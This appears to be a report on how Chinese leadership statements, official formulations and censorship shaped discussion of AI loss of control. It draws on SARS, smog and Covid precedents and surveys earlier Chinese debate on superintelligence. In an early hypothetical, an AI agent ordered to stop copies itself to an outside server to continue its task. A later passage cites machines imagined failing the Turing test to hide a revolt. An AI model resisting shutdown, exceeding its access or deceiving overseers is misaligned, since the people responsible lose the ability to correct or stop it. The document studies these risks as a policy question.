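# Leadership statements and Chinese public discussion of AI loss of control

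## How official statements affect what can be said in China

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Between 2023 and 2026, the leaders of China's ruling Communist Party went from speaking generally about AI safety to publicly naming this danger. Chinese scientists, journalists, companies and internet users also discussed it in those years, and some had started well before.

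In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. The response in China was mixed. In July 2026 Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Communist Party and China's president, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), that included a call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the *Forum* on the speech published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

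The two dates may be connected partly because people could speak about the subject once the top leader had raised it. That explanation assumes the subject was off limits before then, which it may not have been.

### Loss of control and *anquan*

Suppose a company sets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to keep a website running. An engineer orders it to stop, but the agent has already copied itself to a server outside the company, because it could not do its task if it were stopped. The copy continues the task from there, and the engineer has lost control in the full sense. A chatbot that insults a customer is a lesser failure, since the company can still switch it off and repair it.

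The Chinese word *shikong* (失控) covers both cases, and newspapers also use it for a car whose brakes have failed, so each use needs checking. Xi did not define the word in his July 2026 speech. In her DigiChina entry, Arcesati took it to mean roughly that AI systems might misbehave, and she was not convinced the speech showed concern about alignment, the problem of building systems whose goals match what people want. She also noted that the related word "controllable" (可控) can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

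Xi used "controllable" in two senses at a meeting on AI in April 2025. He asked for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", and for "independent and controllable" software and hardware. The editor of DigiChina's *Forum* on that meeting explained that "independent" means free of troublesome foreign dependencies. A count of "controllable" in official texts will therefore include many passages about semiconductor policy.

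The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Sheehan (2024) warned in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that the word blurs the line between extreme risks from AI and much more ordinary matters, such as hacking or politically sensitive content. Translators have to choose how to render it, and the official English version of Xi's 2026 speech refers to AI that is "secure and controllable" in one paragraph and "safe, secure and controllable" in another.

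Context sometimes shows which meaning of *anquan* is intended. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The clause appeared in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biosecurity, while AI-generated content came up in a different section. From this placement, Sheehan concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he could not say which ones.

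Eight months later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and much of AI, released standards that also used the word *anquan*. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese political language, found that violations of "core socialist values" came first in their list of 31 risks. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. One sample set of questions, produced partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. An official who praises progress on AI *anquan* could be referring to either document.

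### Official formulations

Officials also cannot choose their own words freely. An official formulation, or *tifa* (提法), is a fixed phrase that party leaders agree on and that officials, media and experts repeat. Qian Gang stressed in *watchwords the life of the party* (China Media Project, 2012) that the party always uses these phrases deliberately. According to Wang's RAND study, *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), leaders and their advisers first argue over a policy and its wording in internal papers with limited circulation. Once they agree, party media publish the phrase, and everyone below the leadership repeats it exactly, because the party treats a change of wording as a change of policy.

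This repetition is called *biaotai* (表态), or ritual affirmation. A mayor who recites a phrase about AI risk shows his superiors that he is in line with them, but he may have no opinion about AI risk. One local official told the scholar Xueguang Zhou, whom Wang quotes, that a report is not good if it omits the projects assigned by superiors, however much other work it describes.

Wang's main case is a phrase about security in general. In 2014 Xi began to suggest wordings that made national security as important as economic development, which the party had made its top priority. Few officials used them. The phrase that eventually caught on, "integrated approach to development and security", appeared in Chinese newspapers 40 times in 2019. A full meeting of the Central Committee adopted it in October 2020, and newspapers used it 655 times that year and 1,594 times in 2021.

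Wang interprets the quiet years as resistance inside the party, but concedes that nobody could have known this at the time, because the lack of response became apparent only after a response came. The case is suggestive for AI, but limited. It is good evidence that newspapers follow a cue backed by the whole leadership. However, the newspapers took up a phrase, and its 1,594 uses might not include any argument.

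### Which texts carry most weight

The same case shows why a Central Committee decision outranks a speech, even one by Xi. The Central Committee has about 200 senior members, and its decisions result from long bargaining. By the party's own account, the 2013 decision on economic reform took 200 days to draft. Wang puts such collectively approved documents at the top of the public system.

Xi's speeches come next when he publishes them in full, but he has rarely done so with those on AI. Most of his longer remarks on AI came from Politburo study sessions, where an expert lectures the party's top leaders and Xi then speaks. The public gets an account from Xinhua, the state news agency. Two contributors from the consultancy Concordia AI pointed out to DigiChina that the account of the April 2025 session on AI named no particular technology or scenario. Readers therefore can't tell from it whether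 anyone in the room mentioned loss of control.

Wang's ranking covers only party texts. Ministry rules and technical standards have less political standing, but they may affect companies sooner because a regulator can enforce them. The order below reflects both political standing and enforceability. The right-hand columns are partly inference, since there is no official guide to how editors should interpret a standards document.

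| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | For editors and platforms | For researchers and companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decision | The leadership as a body | Prominent coverage in the official wording | Funding and new rules are likely to follow |
| Speech by Xi, in full | Xi | Prominent coverage; safe to quote at length | Phrases to cite in proposals and plans |
| Politburo session summary | Xi, as edited by Xinhua | An account to reprint, with little to add | The direction of policy, without detail |
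| Ministry or CAC rule | One ministry or regulator | What to remove and what to feature | Duties, often with penalties |
| Standards document | A technical committee | Little direct effect | Tests to prepare for; risks worth studying |
| State media commentary | Depends on the byline | A model for their own coverage | How officials currently explain a policy |
| Expert article on a regulator's site | The author, and the regulator that posted it | A safe source to quote | One acceptable reading of a rule |

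State media commentary is hard to rank because its authority varies. Editorials and "commentator" articles in the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, carry views that the Central Committee has approved, so they rank well above a standards document. A signed article in the same paper gives one influential person's opinion.

Wording can also move from lower-level documents into leadership statements. In September 2021, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms calling for AI to stay "always under human control". Sheehan described the norms as soft law from a single ministry that did not claim to speak for the leadership. Two years later, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative called for nearly the same thing. "Loss of control" also appeared in a lower-level document first. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping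 Human Control* (2026), it was already a concern of the 2024 national AI safety framework, a standards committee document, two years before Xi used the term about AI.

Newspaper editors often have little choice about what they print. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (Waight, Yuan, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied articles that the government writes and newspapers have to reprint with light changes. It identified these articles by finding near-identical texts in at least ten of 46 newspapers on the same day. According to *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, these articles rose from 6.7% of party papers' front-page articles in 2012 to 20.3% in 2021, and made up more than half of all articles on sensitive political dates.

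Scripts account for about a fifth of articles on national politics but under 1% of those on business. A story about a company's new model is probably closer to business, while a speech by Xi about AI is national politics. A leadership statement could therefore bring a burst of articles on AI risk that vary less than earlier ones.

Researchers and companies have more room to interpret official statements. Wang notes that the government often pays for research that develops a new official concept, so when a leading document includes a phrase about AI risk, scholars can cite it and apply for funding to study it. Companies try to guess the next rule. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended the 2026 conference for DigiChina, described officials on stage choosing their words carefully, which firms would then interpret as guidance.

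### Banned, tolerated and encouraged subjects

For platforms the CAC has written the grades down. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents* (2019), in force since March 2020, contain three lists:

- Article 6 bans content outright, for example anything that endangers national security, or rumours that disturb economic and social order.
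- Article 7 covers content that producers must "prevent and resist", such as exaggerated headlines and improper comment on disasters.
- Article 5 covers content the CAC encourages, including publicity for party policy and for major decisions of the Central Committee.

Whatever is on none of the lists is, in effect, tolerated.

Under Article 11, the CAC encourages platforms to put Article 5 material on front pages, in recommendations and in hot-search rankings, and forbids them to put Article 7 material there. A platform that breaks the prohibition can expect a summons and a warning, and in serious cases an order to stop updating. The rule sets no penalty for failing to promote encouraged content, though the pressure to do so has grown. The People's Daily's *健全网络生态治理长效机制 持续营造风清气正的网络空间* (2025), a summary of a Politburo session on online content, calls for guiding platforms and independent accounts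 to spread "positive energy", meaning upbeat material in line with party values. In July 2026 the CAC proposed expanding the country's basic internet rules from 27 articles to 94, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026).

The rule gives platforms a reason to feature articles that publicise leadership statements. Once the Central Committee has mentioned AI safety in a decision, an article publicising that decision counts as encouraged content. An article that disputes the decision, or goes much further than it does, does not get this status under the rule.

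None of the three lists mentions AI, so under the rule's wording, warnings about loss of control of AI have been tolerated content since 2020. But several of the items can be read broadly. A censor could treat a false report that a company's model had escaped as a rumour, or a headline about the end of humanity as an exaggeration, and Article 7 ends with a clause covering anything else that harms the online environment. How officials have applied the rule matters more than its wording. They can also treat claims within one subject differently, and might encourage discussion of AI risk but still object to calls to stop developing AI.

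### Three explanations

Showing that an official statement widened a discussion requires evidence that the discussion was narrower before. This evidence could include deleted articles, leaked orders to editors, or journalists' accounts of stories they had to drop. Such material exists for other subjects. For example, Waight and colleagues had more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives.

A lack of published discussion is little proof of censorship by itself, because editors who found the subject remote would have published as little about it as editors ordered to avoid it. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina, argued that Chinese decision makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant matter while those models lagged behind American ones.

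In 2021 Wen Gao, a computer scientist who had lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. Gao and colleagues wrote that if such a system began to improve itself, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. Sheehan treats the paper as an early sign of concern among China's leading scientists. At least one well-connected researcher could therefore publish this argument five years before Xi's speech, though that doesn't show that a newspaper could have put it on the front page.

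The growth in discussion has three possible explanations. The first is cue-following, where people spoke more because a leadership statement showed them it was allowed. The second is anticipation, where the discussion came first and the leaders took it up. This is plausible because, as Sheehan observes, academics fill the government's advisory bodies. The third is a common cause, where leaders and the public both responded to something else, such as a powerful new model or a warning from abroad. The explanation may differ between groups, since a scientist on an advisory committee can speak earlier than a newspaper editor who has to wait for the official wording.

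## Air pollution and epidemics: how earlier subjects opened and closed, 2003–2020

During the SARS epidemic of 2003, the long argument over city smog and the first months of Covid-19, Chinese officials restricted discussion, then let people speak much more freely, and later tightened control again. All three cases left direct evidence of restriction, such as bans, sacked editors and deleted articles, so they give some idea of what happens when China's leaders actually open a subject.

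### SARS, 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and sometimes fatal pneumonia, began spreading in the southern province of Guangdong in late 2002. Local newspapers dismissed talk of an unknown virus as a rumour. On 8 February 2003, people in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, began forwarding a text message about a "fatal flu" in the city. They sent it 40 million times that day, according to Zeitlin's *SARS and the Chinese Media*. Three days later, Guangzhou's newspapers printed case numbers, and for about a week the province's press questioned the government's response. On 23 February, provincial propaganda officials reimposed their ban. In March, while the national legislature met, the central government banned all negative news and told the media not to report the World Health Organization's first global warning about the disease.

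China's leaders first spoke publicly about SARS on 2 April, when Premier Wen Jiabao chaired a meeting on it. The meeting declared that SARS had "already been brought under effective control", as Fewsmith recounts in *China's Response to SARS*. The next day the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that Beijing had 12 cases and three deaths.

Jiang Yanyong, a semi-retired surgeon at a military hospital in Beijing, knew this was false. He wrote to China Central Television and to Phoenix Television in Hong Kong, but neither responded, according to China Digital Times. His statement reached the American magazine TIME, which published it on 8 April in *Beijing's SARS Attack* (2003). In it, Jiang said that one military hospital had admitted 60 SARS patients, seven of whom had died.

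The leaders changed their tone over the next twelve days. On 13 April Wen called the situation "extremely grave", though still under control. On 17 April the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body, warned officials against covering up cases. On 20 April the party removed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, and officials raised the city's case count from 37 to 339.

Wen's meeting on 2 April had not opened up discussion, because its message was that there was little to discuss. The dismissals and the corrected figure were the first signals editors could act on. By Zeitlin's account, the news media were free to report from 20 April. The business magazine *Caijing* published its SARS issue that same day, having already put three teams of reporters on the story.

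On 25 April Li Changchun, the Politburo member in charge of propaganda, asked the media to emphasise the "great national spirit", and Fewsmith observed that reports then converged on patriotism. Newspapers could still criticise local officials, but according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak*, they portrayed the central government as the people's rescuer and could not discuss how censorship had helped the disease spread.

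The opening lasted about two months. In June authorities closed the newspaper *Beijing Xinbao* and kept an issue of *Caijing* off the newsstands. In July the Propaganda Department told at least one television station not to invite academics to discuss the government's handling of SARS. Jiang Yanyong, the doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS outbreak, remained a sensitive figure for the rest of his life. When he died in 2023, censors suppressed the news and even his name, LAist reported.

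### Air pollution, 2008–2015

In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing put an air sensor on its roof and began posting the readings on Twitter. The sensor measured PM2.5, particles no more than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. The city's public reports left these particles out, so it could announce acceptable air when the embassy's readings were alarming. Chinese diplomats complained to the Americans in 2009 that the readings were confusing the public.

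The dispute became a mass campaign in November 2011. Pan Shiyi, a property developer, asked his seven million followers on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, whether the country needed a stricter standard. Tens of thousands called for better measurements, according to The Ecologist's *Beijing's blue skies...or little white lies?* Within two days, a vice-minister of environment conceded that Beijing's measurement system was "limited", according to NASA Earthdata's *Crazy bad air*.

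On 6 January 2012 the city government agreed to publish PM2.5 figures. Saiget (2012) attributed the decision to the campaign in *Beijing to issue new smog data after online outcry*. National air quality standards that included PM2.5 followed in March. Caixin's *China Goes to War on PM2.5* (2012) also credited public pressure. The public had taken up the issue well before the leadership did, helped by a foreign source of data that Chinese officials couldn't shut down.

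After severe smog in January 2013, state media covered air pollution openly and extensively, although some of the most important questions about it were still not open to discussion. Xu and Sun, in *Propaganda innovation and resilient governance*, collected all 92 items on smog that the *People's Daily* published that year. Readers could learn the chemical composition of smog, the number of smoggy days and how to protect their health. The newspaper left out the real causes and who was responsible, and it did not cite a single environmental group. Xu and Sun call this "controlled transparency".

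In 2014 Premier Li Keqiang declared a "war on pollution". On 28 February 2015 Chai Jing, a well-known former state television reporter, tested how much public discussion this allowed by releasing *Under the Dome*, a self-funded documentary on the causes and dangers of smog. Reports of its audience within about a week range from 100 million to more than 200 million. These figures count clicks, and Senses of Cinema (2015) cautioned that nobody knows how many different people watched or how many finished the film.

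Officials welcomed the film at first. State media promoted it, and the new environment minister, Chen Jining, compared it to *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book on pesticides that energised the American environmental movement. On 6 March the party's central propaganda department ordered video sites to delete the film, as Wong (2015) reported in the *New York Times*. The next day Chen avoided mentioning it.

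Censors had started earlier. *Social-media messages in China censored, new research reveals* (2015) reports research by Matthew Auer and King-wa Fu, who found that censors deleted posts about the film by hundreds of Weibo users on 1 and 2 March, while it was still online and officials were still praising it. The deleted posts included condemnations of the state and photographs of people demonstrating against pollution. Auer and Fu think the censors objected to the fact that people were demonstrating, not to what their placards said.

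The order to delete the film came during the annual meeting of the national legislature, despite the premier's declaration and a minister's praise. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested that the leaders may simply have wanted attention on the meeting. Discussion of air pollution remained partly open. Weibo users could still complain about the removal, according to Gulf Times' *China blocks video on smog after it goes viral*. In the winter of 2016–17, Xu and Sun followed 57 posts on smog from independent accounts on WeChat, the country's main messaging app, and found that censors had removed ten. The sample is small and came from one researcher's own contacts and subscriptions.

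### Covid-19, December 2019 to spring 2020

Doctors in Wuhan knew about the new coronavirus weeks before the public did. According to *Inside the heart of the pandemic* (2021), a Financial Times investigation, the lung specialist Zhao Jianping saw suspected cases on 27 December 2019, was sure the disease could pass between people, and told the city's disease control centre at once. At the end of the month another doctor, Li Wenliang, warned colleagues in a private chat group. Police threatened him and accused him of spreading rumours. Leaked documents described by The Japan Times (2020) show that censors began restricting news of the outbreak in early January, before scientists had definitively identified the virus.

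The official position changed on 20 January 2020. Zhong Nanshan, a doctor who had helped expose the SARS cover-up, said on state television that the virus was spreading from person to person. WNYC's *Critics Say China Has Suppressed And Censored Information In Coronavirus Outbreak* reports that Xi made his first public comment the same day, calling it "of utmost importance to prevent and control" the outbreak. The government then gave major news organisations surprisingly free access to Wuhan, according to WIRED's *Inside the Early Days of China's Coronavirus Coverup*, and sealed off the city on 23 January.

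Some of the best Chinese investigative journalism in years followed. Three dozen Caixin journalists produced a four-part series that included a detailed account of how Wuhan's government had concealed the outbreak. In *The Regret of Wuhan*, a cover story for *China News Weekly*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the seven weeks before 20 January and asked how officials had missed the chance to contain the virus. The magazine published the story online on 5 February, and within a day it had disappeared from the magazine's site and the main news portals.

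Officials were therefore opening and closing the subject at the same time. Nine journalism graduates who ran an account called *Young Weekly* listed 41 deleted articles, which The China Project translated in *All the early COVID-19 stories censored off Chinese internet* (2020). The earliest dated from 23 January, three days after Zhong's interview, and the latest from 13 March. Many contained doctors' testimony. *Young Weekly*'s own article stayed online for only a few hours.

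Ordinary internet users had less protection than reporters. *Censored Contagion* (2020), a report by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, cites an announcement that police had punished 254 people for "spreading rumours" between 22 and 28 January. Investigative reporters had the most freedom that same week. Xi's statement had made the outbreak an approved subject without giving general permission to discuss it.

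On 10 March the magazine *People* published an interview with Ai Fen, head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital. She had shared the diagnostic report that led Li and others to raise the alarm. Xi visited Wuhan the same day, and censors removed the article within hours. Readers reposted it in foreign languages and Morse code, which Hong Kong Free Press (2020) found both ingenious and sad. In May police arrested Zhang Zhan, a citizen journalist who had travelled to Wuhan, and prosecutors later charged her with "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", according to the China Media Project.

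### Why officials open a subject, and who gets through

Maria Repnikova, a communication scholar at Georgia State University, has studied critical journalism in China through 120 interviews. In *Media Politics in China* (Made in China Journal, 2017), an interview about her book of the same name, she explained that the party has long endorsed "media supervision", meaning reports that expose official failings. Beijing needs these reports because local officials hide problems from it. But it has never given journalists legal protection for writing them, so they depend on officials' tolerance for each story.

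Journalists have learned to work within this arrangement. Repnikova (2020), in *The Subtle Muckrakers of the Coronavirus Epidemic*, noted that local officials directly control only the media registered in their own province, and most in-depth reports from Wuhan came from outlets based elsewhere. Reporters also voiced criticism by quoting experts, or told the story of one suffering family and let readers draw the conclusion. They blamed specific local culprits because blaming the central government would have been much more dangerous.

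Repnikova argues that officials usually stop allowing public discussion once a crisis threatens social stability, particularly when blame starts to shift from local officials to Beijing. After the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, which killed more than 69,000 people, officials allowed investigations for a few weeks, and reporters found that badly built schools had added to the death toll. The government rebuilt the schools quickly but barred further reporting on who was responsible. Frenkiel (2019), in *Critical Journalism in China*, a review of Repnikova's book, notes that Sichuan's officials also lobbied to censor a newspaper based in another province.

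This account fits the two epidemics better than it fits smog, where discussion grew over several years and no single scandal started it. Andrew Mertha's work on policy campaigns is more helpful there. Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, studied officials, journalists and activists who push for a change of policy, and compared three disputes over dams in south-western China at about the same time:

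- At Dujiangyan, opponents argued that a dam would ruin a 2,000-year-old irrigation system. Almost 200 media outlets took up the story, and Sichuan's government cancelled the project in August 2003.
- On the Nu River, an official at the national environment agency worked with activists who could find him sympathetic experts. Premier Wen suspended the project in February 2004, though the dispute continued for years.
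- At Pubugou, residents wanted better compensation for losing their homes. Between 50,000 and 100,000 of them occupied the site. The government called it a matter of social stability, sent in police and imposed a near-total news blackout, and the protest delayed the dam by only a year.

Mertha attributes the different results mainly to framing. Campaigners did well when they could describe their cause as something the state already valued, such as cultural heritage, and when some part of the government had a professional reason to support them. The PM2.5 campaigners had a similar advantage because they were asking for better measurement of a health threat. The demonstrators whose photographs disappeared in March 2015 were in a position more like that of the Pubugou residents.

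Both scholars did much of their research on the years before Xi came to power in 2012. Repnikova said in 2017 that the grey zone for critical reporting had "definitely shrunk" under him, but the coverage from Wuhan in 2020 showed that some of it remained.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

People could check official accounts of smog and disease against other evidence. The embassy's sensor measured the pollution, doctors counted their patients, and millions of people could feel the air in their throats. Loss of control over AI, in the full sense, was still a forecast when Chinese people began to discuss it. There were no patients to count, and no minister had announced a false figure for someone like Jiang to correct. A shortage of articles about it is therefore harder to interpret than Chinese newspapers' silence about SARS in March 2003, when people were dying and editors had orders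 not to report it.

Whether officials can be blamed also matters. In both epidemics, reporters could accuse officials below the top leadership of hiding something, and the leadership could present itself as correcting the problem. No Chinese official has been accused of letting an AI system escape. Censors thus had less cause to suppress warnings about loss of control, which may help explain why Gao and colleagues could publish theirs in 2021. The leadership also had less to gain from deliberately opening discussion, because no local official was hiding information it needed. Discussion of AI loss of control may never have gone through the closure, release and renewed closure seen with SARS.

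Smog is probably the closest of the three precedents, because the discussion built up over years and drew on warnings from abroad. It also suggests where the limits on discussing AI might lie. The *People's Daily* could keep printing measurements and expert advice on smog while avoiding the question of responsibility, and AI safety can be covered in the same technical way. But AI development is national policy, so anyone who calls for a pause is disputing a decision of the central leadership, with no local official to blame instead.

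## Superintelligence in Chinese public discussion before ChatGPT, 2014–2022

Whether machines could think was once a political question in China. In the Mao era, a Sun Yat-sen University journal published *The Ideological Struggle over Whether Machines Can Think*, a study guide that the philosopher Xiong Maosheng had overseen more than ten years earlier. The editors recommended it for attacking the "reactionary" belief in thinking machines, and named the Soviet leadership as a main promoter of the related idea that computers devalue the human brain. Anyone who warned that computers might outwit people risked being associated with reactionary or Soviet ideas.

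By 2014, science reporters were asking engineers the same question, often after a warning from abroad about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task.

### Hawking, Bostrom and science fiction

In June 2014 the British physicist Stephen Hawking told an American comedy programme that AI could become a real danger in the not too distant future. *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, printed the warning within days. In *Where Is Robot "Evolution" Stuck?* (2014), the newspaper's reporter Liu Xiaoying asked two Chinese researchers whether Hawking was right.

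In the feature, which ran on page 7, Wu Xinyu, of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen, said Hawking was wrong, at least in the short term. Wu said robots came nowhere near human imagination, and engineers could hardly build imagination into a machine before anyone understood how the brain produced it. Zhao Shuying, who headed an AI and robotics institute at Northeastern University, agreed with Hawking that people would lose a fight with robots. She also rejected the idea that robots can't multiply without people, since they could already build other robots on production lines.

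In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate would likewise depend on a machine much more intelligent than people. Humanity's one advantage, in his view, is that it moves first and can try to set the starting conditions. CITIC Press, a state-owned publisher, published a Chinese edition in 2015. Other readers encountered the argument through the American blog Wait But Why, whose two-part essay on AI drew heavily on Bostrom. A Chinese translation of the essay spread on WeChat and on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site popular with technology workers and students.

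Citations give a rough idea of the reach of *Superintelligence*. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) analysed 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts from November 2014 to the end of 2020. Researchers wrote nearly half of the WeChat articles, and WeChat authors frequently cited *Superintelligence*, among other works. Zhihu authors, mostly members of the general public, seldom cited foreign scholarship but often mentioned *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, mainly when discussing whether AI might threaten humanity.

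Science fiction also gave academics a way to explain the idea in newspapers. On 17 April 2015, the Shanghai daily *Wenhui Bao* published Liu Liyuan's *Is Artificial Intelligence Humanity's "Terminator"?* Its main source was Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who had just co-translated a collection of science fiction from the journal *Nature*. Jiang used the film *Lucy*, about a woman whose mental powers grow explosively, to describe how AI might develop. He said AI could take decades to match people but might then surpass them in as little as two years. If people lost control, the loss would start when AI matched them and be complete by the time it surpassed them.

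Eleven years before Xi's speech, Jiang used the word *shikong* ("loss of control") in its full sense. He called AI and bioengineering the two most dangerous things people were doing. He had also imagined that machines planning a revolt would agree to fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, to avoid alarming anyone.

Liu gave doubters plenty of space. Jay Lee, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, said software could not think for itself because people had to program it. Chen Zifu, a doctoral student in the history of science, thought nobody was close to simulating a brain, though he worried that people could not control what values a machine would form from human knowledge. Later that year, *Science & Technology Review*, a journal of China's official association for scientists, reprinted the article in a special issue for the World Robot Conference.

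In June 2018, Chen Yingying guided readers of the Chinese newsletter News Lab through a *New Yorker* essay on whether to be frightened of AI. For readers with only half a minute, Chen summarised the essay's answer as yes.

### AlphaGo and the ban on live coverage

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at go, a board game that began in China about 2,500 years ago. Google said 60 million people in China watched online, according to McDonald of the Associated Press.

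The AlphaGo match became Chinese scholars' most common example of a machine overtaking people. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022) reviewed 262 Chinese journal articles on AI ethics from the decade to 2020. AlphaGo came up 28 times, more than any other case, and scholars used it to discuss threats to human agency.

Some writers drew the opposite lesson from AlphaGo. *How "Strong AI" Will Change the World* (2016), an essay on the website of *People's Tribune*, a magazine under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, described AlphaGo as just a tool. It argued that machines would not lose control under present conditions, and that any "loss of control" would be of the same kind as an accident with an aircraft, a dam or a nuclear plant.

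In late April 2017 Hawking spoke by video to the Global Mobile Internet Conference in Beijing and warned that powerful AI could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. A month later AlphaGo played China's 19-year-old champion, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen, near Shanghai. Chinese media had covered the match heavily in advance, but a video editor at a Shanghai streaming company told Quartz that on 19 May she learned of a ban on live coverage and had to call back staff who were already in Wuzhen.

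The leaked order, as quoted by IBTimes UK, said that the match "may not be broadcast live in any form", and it also banned live text commentary. *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017) reported that one Weibo user asked whether the political environment had become so dangerous that the media could not cover an event of such public interest.

This is clear evidence of censorship around an AI event, but it does not show that officials objected to talk of machines surpassing humans. Newspapers and websites could still report that AlphaGo had won. McDonald found that their reports on the first game were brief and that none mentioned Google. One journalist told Quartz that his publication had orders not to name the company, while another could name it but not write about its products. Google had largely left China in 2010, and Fortune (2017) noted that its main services had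 long been blocked there. The orders make much more sense as an attempt to deny Google publicity. Officials may also have disliked the idea of a national hero losing on live television, but that would have little to do with AI risk.

On 6 July 2017 the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience in Beijing that inorganic beings would gradually replace organic humans. *Wenhui Bao* (文汇报, 2017) printed a reply by the scholar Yu Hai, who noted that Harari himself thought machines had intelligence but no consciousness. Yu argued that machines could not end humanity without consciousness, and he trusted future generations not to let their own creation destroy them. Bostrom's argument requires only a very capable machine with harmful goals, not a conscious one, so Yu's reply works better against Harari than against Bostrom.

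### What Chinese scientists and philosophers argued

Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, wrote about a machine "superbrain" as early as 2015. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he saw no fundamental barrier to copying the brain's functions in a machine. He reasoned that such a machine would eventually surpass people because it could run without rest, cooperate with others at any scale and keep improving itself.

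Up to this point Huang's argument resembles Bostrom's, but he was much more hopeful about the result. He expected the superbrain to be less narrow-minded than people, and imagined humanity merging into a grander stage of evolution. He admitted he might be too optimistic, and said it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils.

Sheehan dates public concern among China's leading scientists to around 2020. Huang's article is five years older, though it expressed at least as much hope as concern. By 2021 he had become more cautious, and was one of Gao Wen's six co-authors on the paper about catastrophic risk. It listed three sources of danger:

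- People could not interpret how the models worked.
- Algorithms and hardware could be unreliable.
- A system's "consciousness" could become uncontrollable, which in places seems to mean that it might deliberately evade human control.

Its remedies were less clear. The paper proposed evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs through variation and selection, as a feasible way to give AI human values. A paragraph later it called this extremely difficult and concluded that the only way was to emulate a whole human brain. The review of Chinese scientists' views found much of this confused. Still, the paper shows that prominent researchers were willing to raise the concern publicly before they had worked out a solution.

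Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, went further into what an answer might require. In 2018 the researcher Jeffrey Ding translated a long essay by Zhao for his newsletter on Chinese AI. As Ding, in *The Bostrom of China?*, summarised it, Zhao separated near-term worries, such as unemployment and AI weapons, from superintelligence, which he regarded as a threat to humanity's existence. He proposed several conditions for safety:

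- Energy should be practically unlimited, for example from extremely efficient solar power, so that people and machines would not compete for it.
- Engineers should build in a kind of bomb that destroys an AI system if it tries to modify its own program.
- The world needs a new kind of politics, which Zhao based on *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), his theory of a political order that includes everyone.

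The bomb would work only if the system could not find and disable it first, and a superintelligence might be very good at that. The energy condition is also weaker than it seems, since a machine might compete with people for land or materials. But Zhao addressed the control problem directly, and he later wrote a book on AI. The Commercial Press, one of China's oldest publishers, released it in Beijing in 2022, according to Zhou's *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*.

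Other philosophers accepted the danger but were less pessimistic. In *Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Han Shuifa of Peking University wrote that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even destroy people, but complained that popular opinion about AI was helpless and pessimistic. He thought that people become more capable as they build more capable machines, and that they should now consciously direct their own evolution. This is reassuring only if people can keep pace with the machines. Hawking had warned that biological evolution would be too slow, as *Wenhui Bao* explained to its readers in 2015.

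One Marxist reply attributed the danger to AI's owners rather than to the machine. In *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, Yuan Wei argued that AI's benefits and risks both come from how people use it, and that this use depends on society's mode of production. Some Zhihu users reasoned similarly. One predicted that capitalists would hold AI back because workers who lost their wages could no longer buy anything, whereas common ownership would let machines end wage labour. On this view, uncontrollable machines are hardly a separate problem. Marxist writers had once attacked the idea of a thinking machine, but by this period Yuan's argument was one position among several.

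The computer scientist Zhang Bo, who helped found the field of AI in China, told the 2022 World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks that people could not properly direct or explain, and about deepfake fraud. This is closer to the lesser sense of *shikong*, but Zhang used the language of lost control at a conference that the government organises.

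### The Beijing AI Principles

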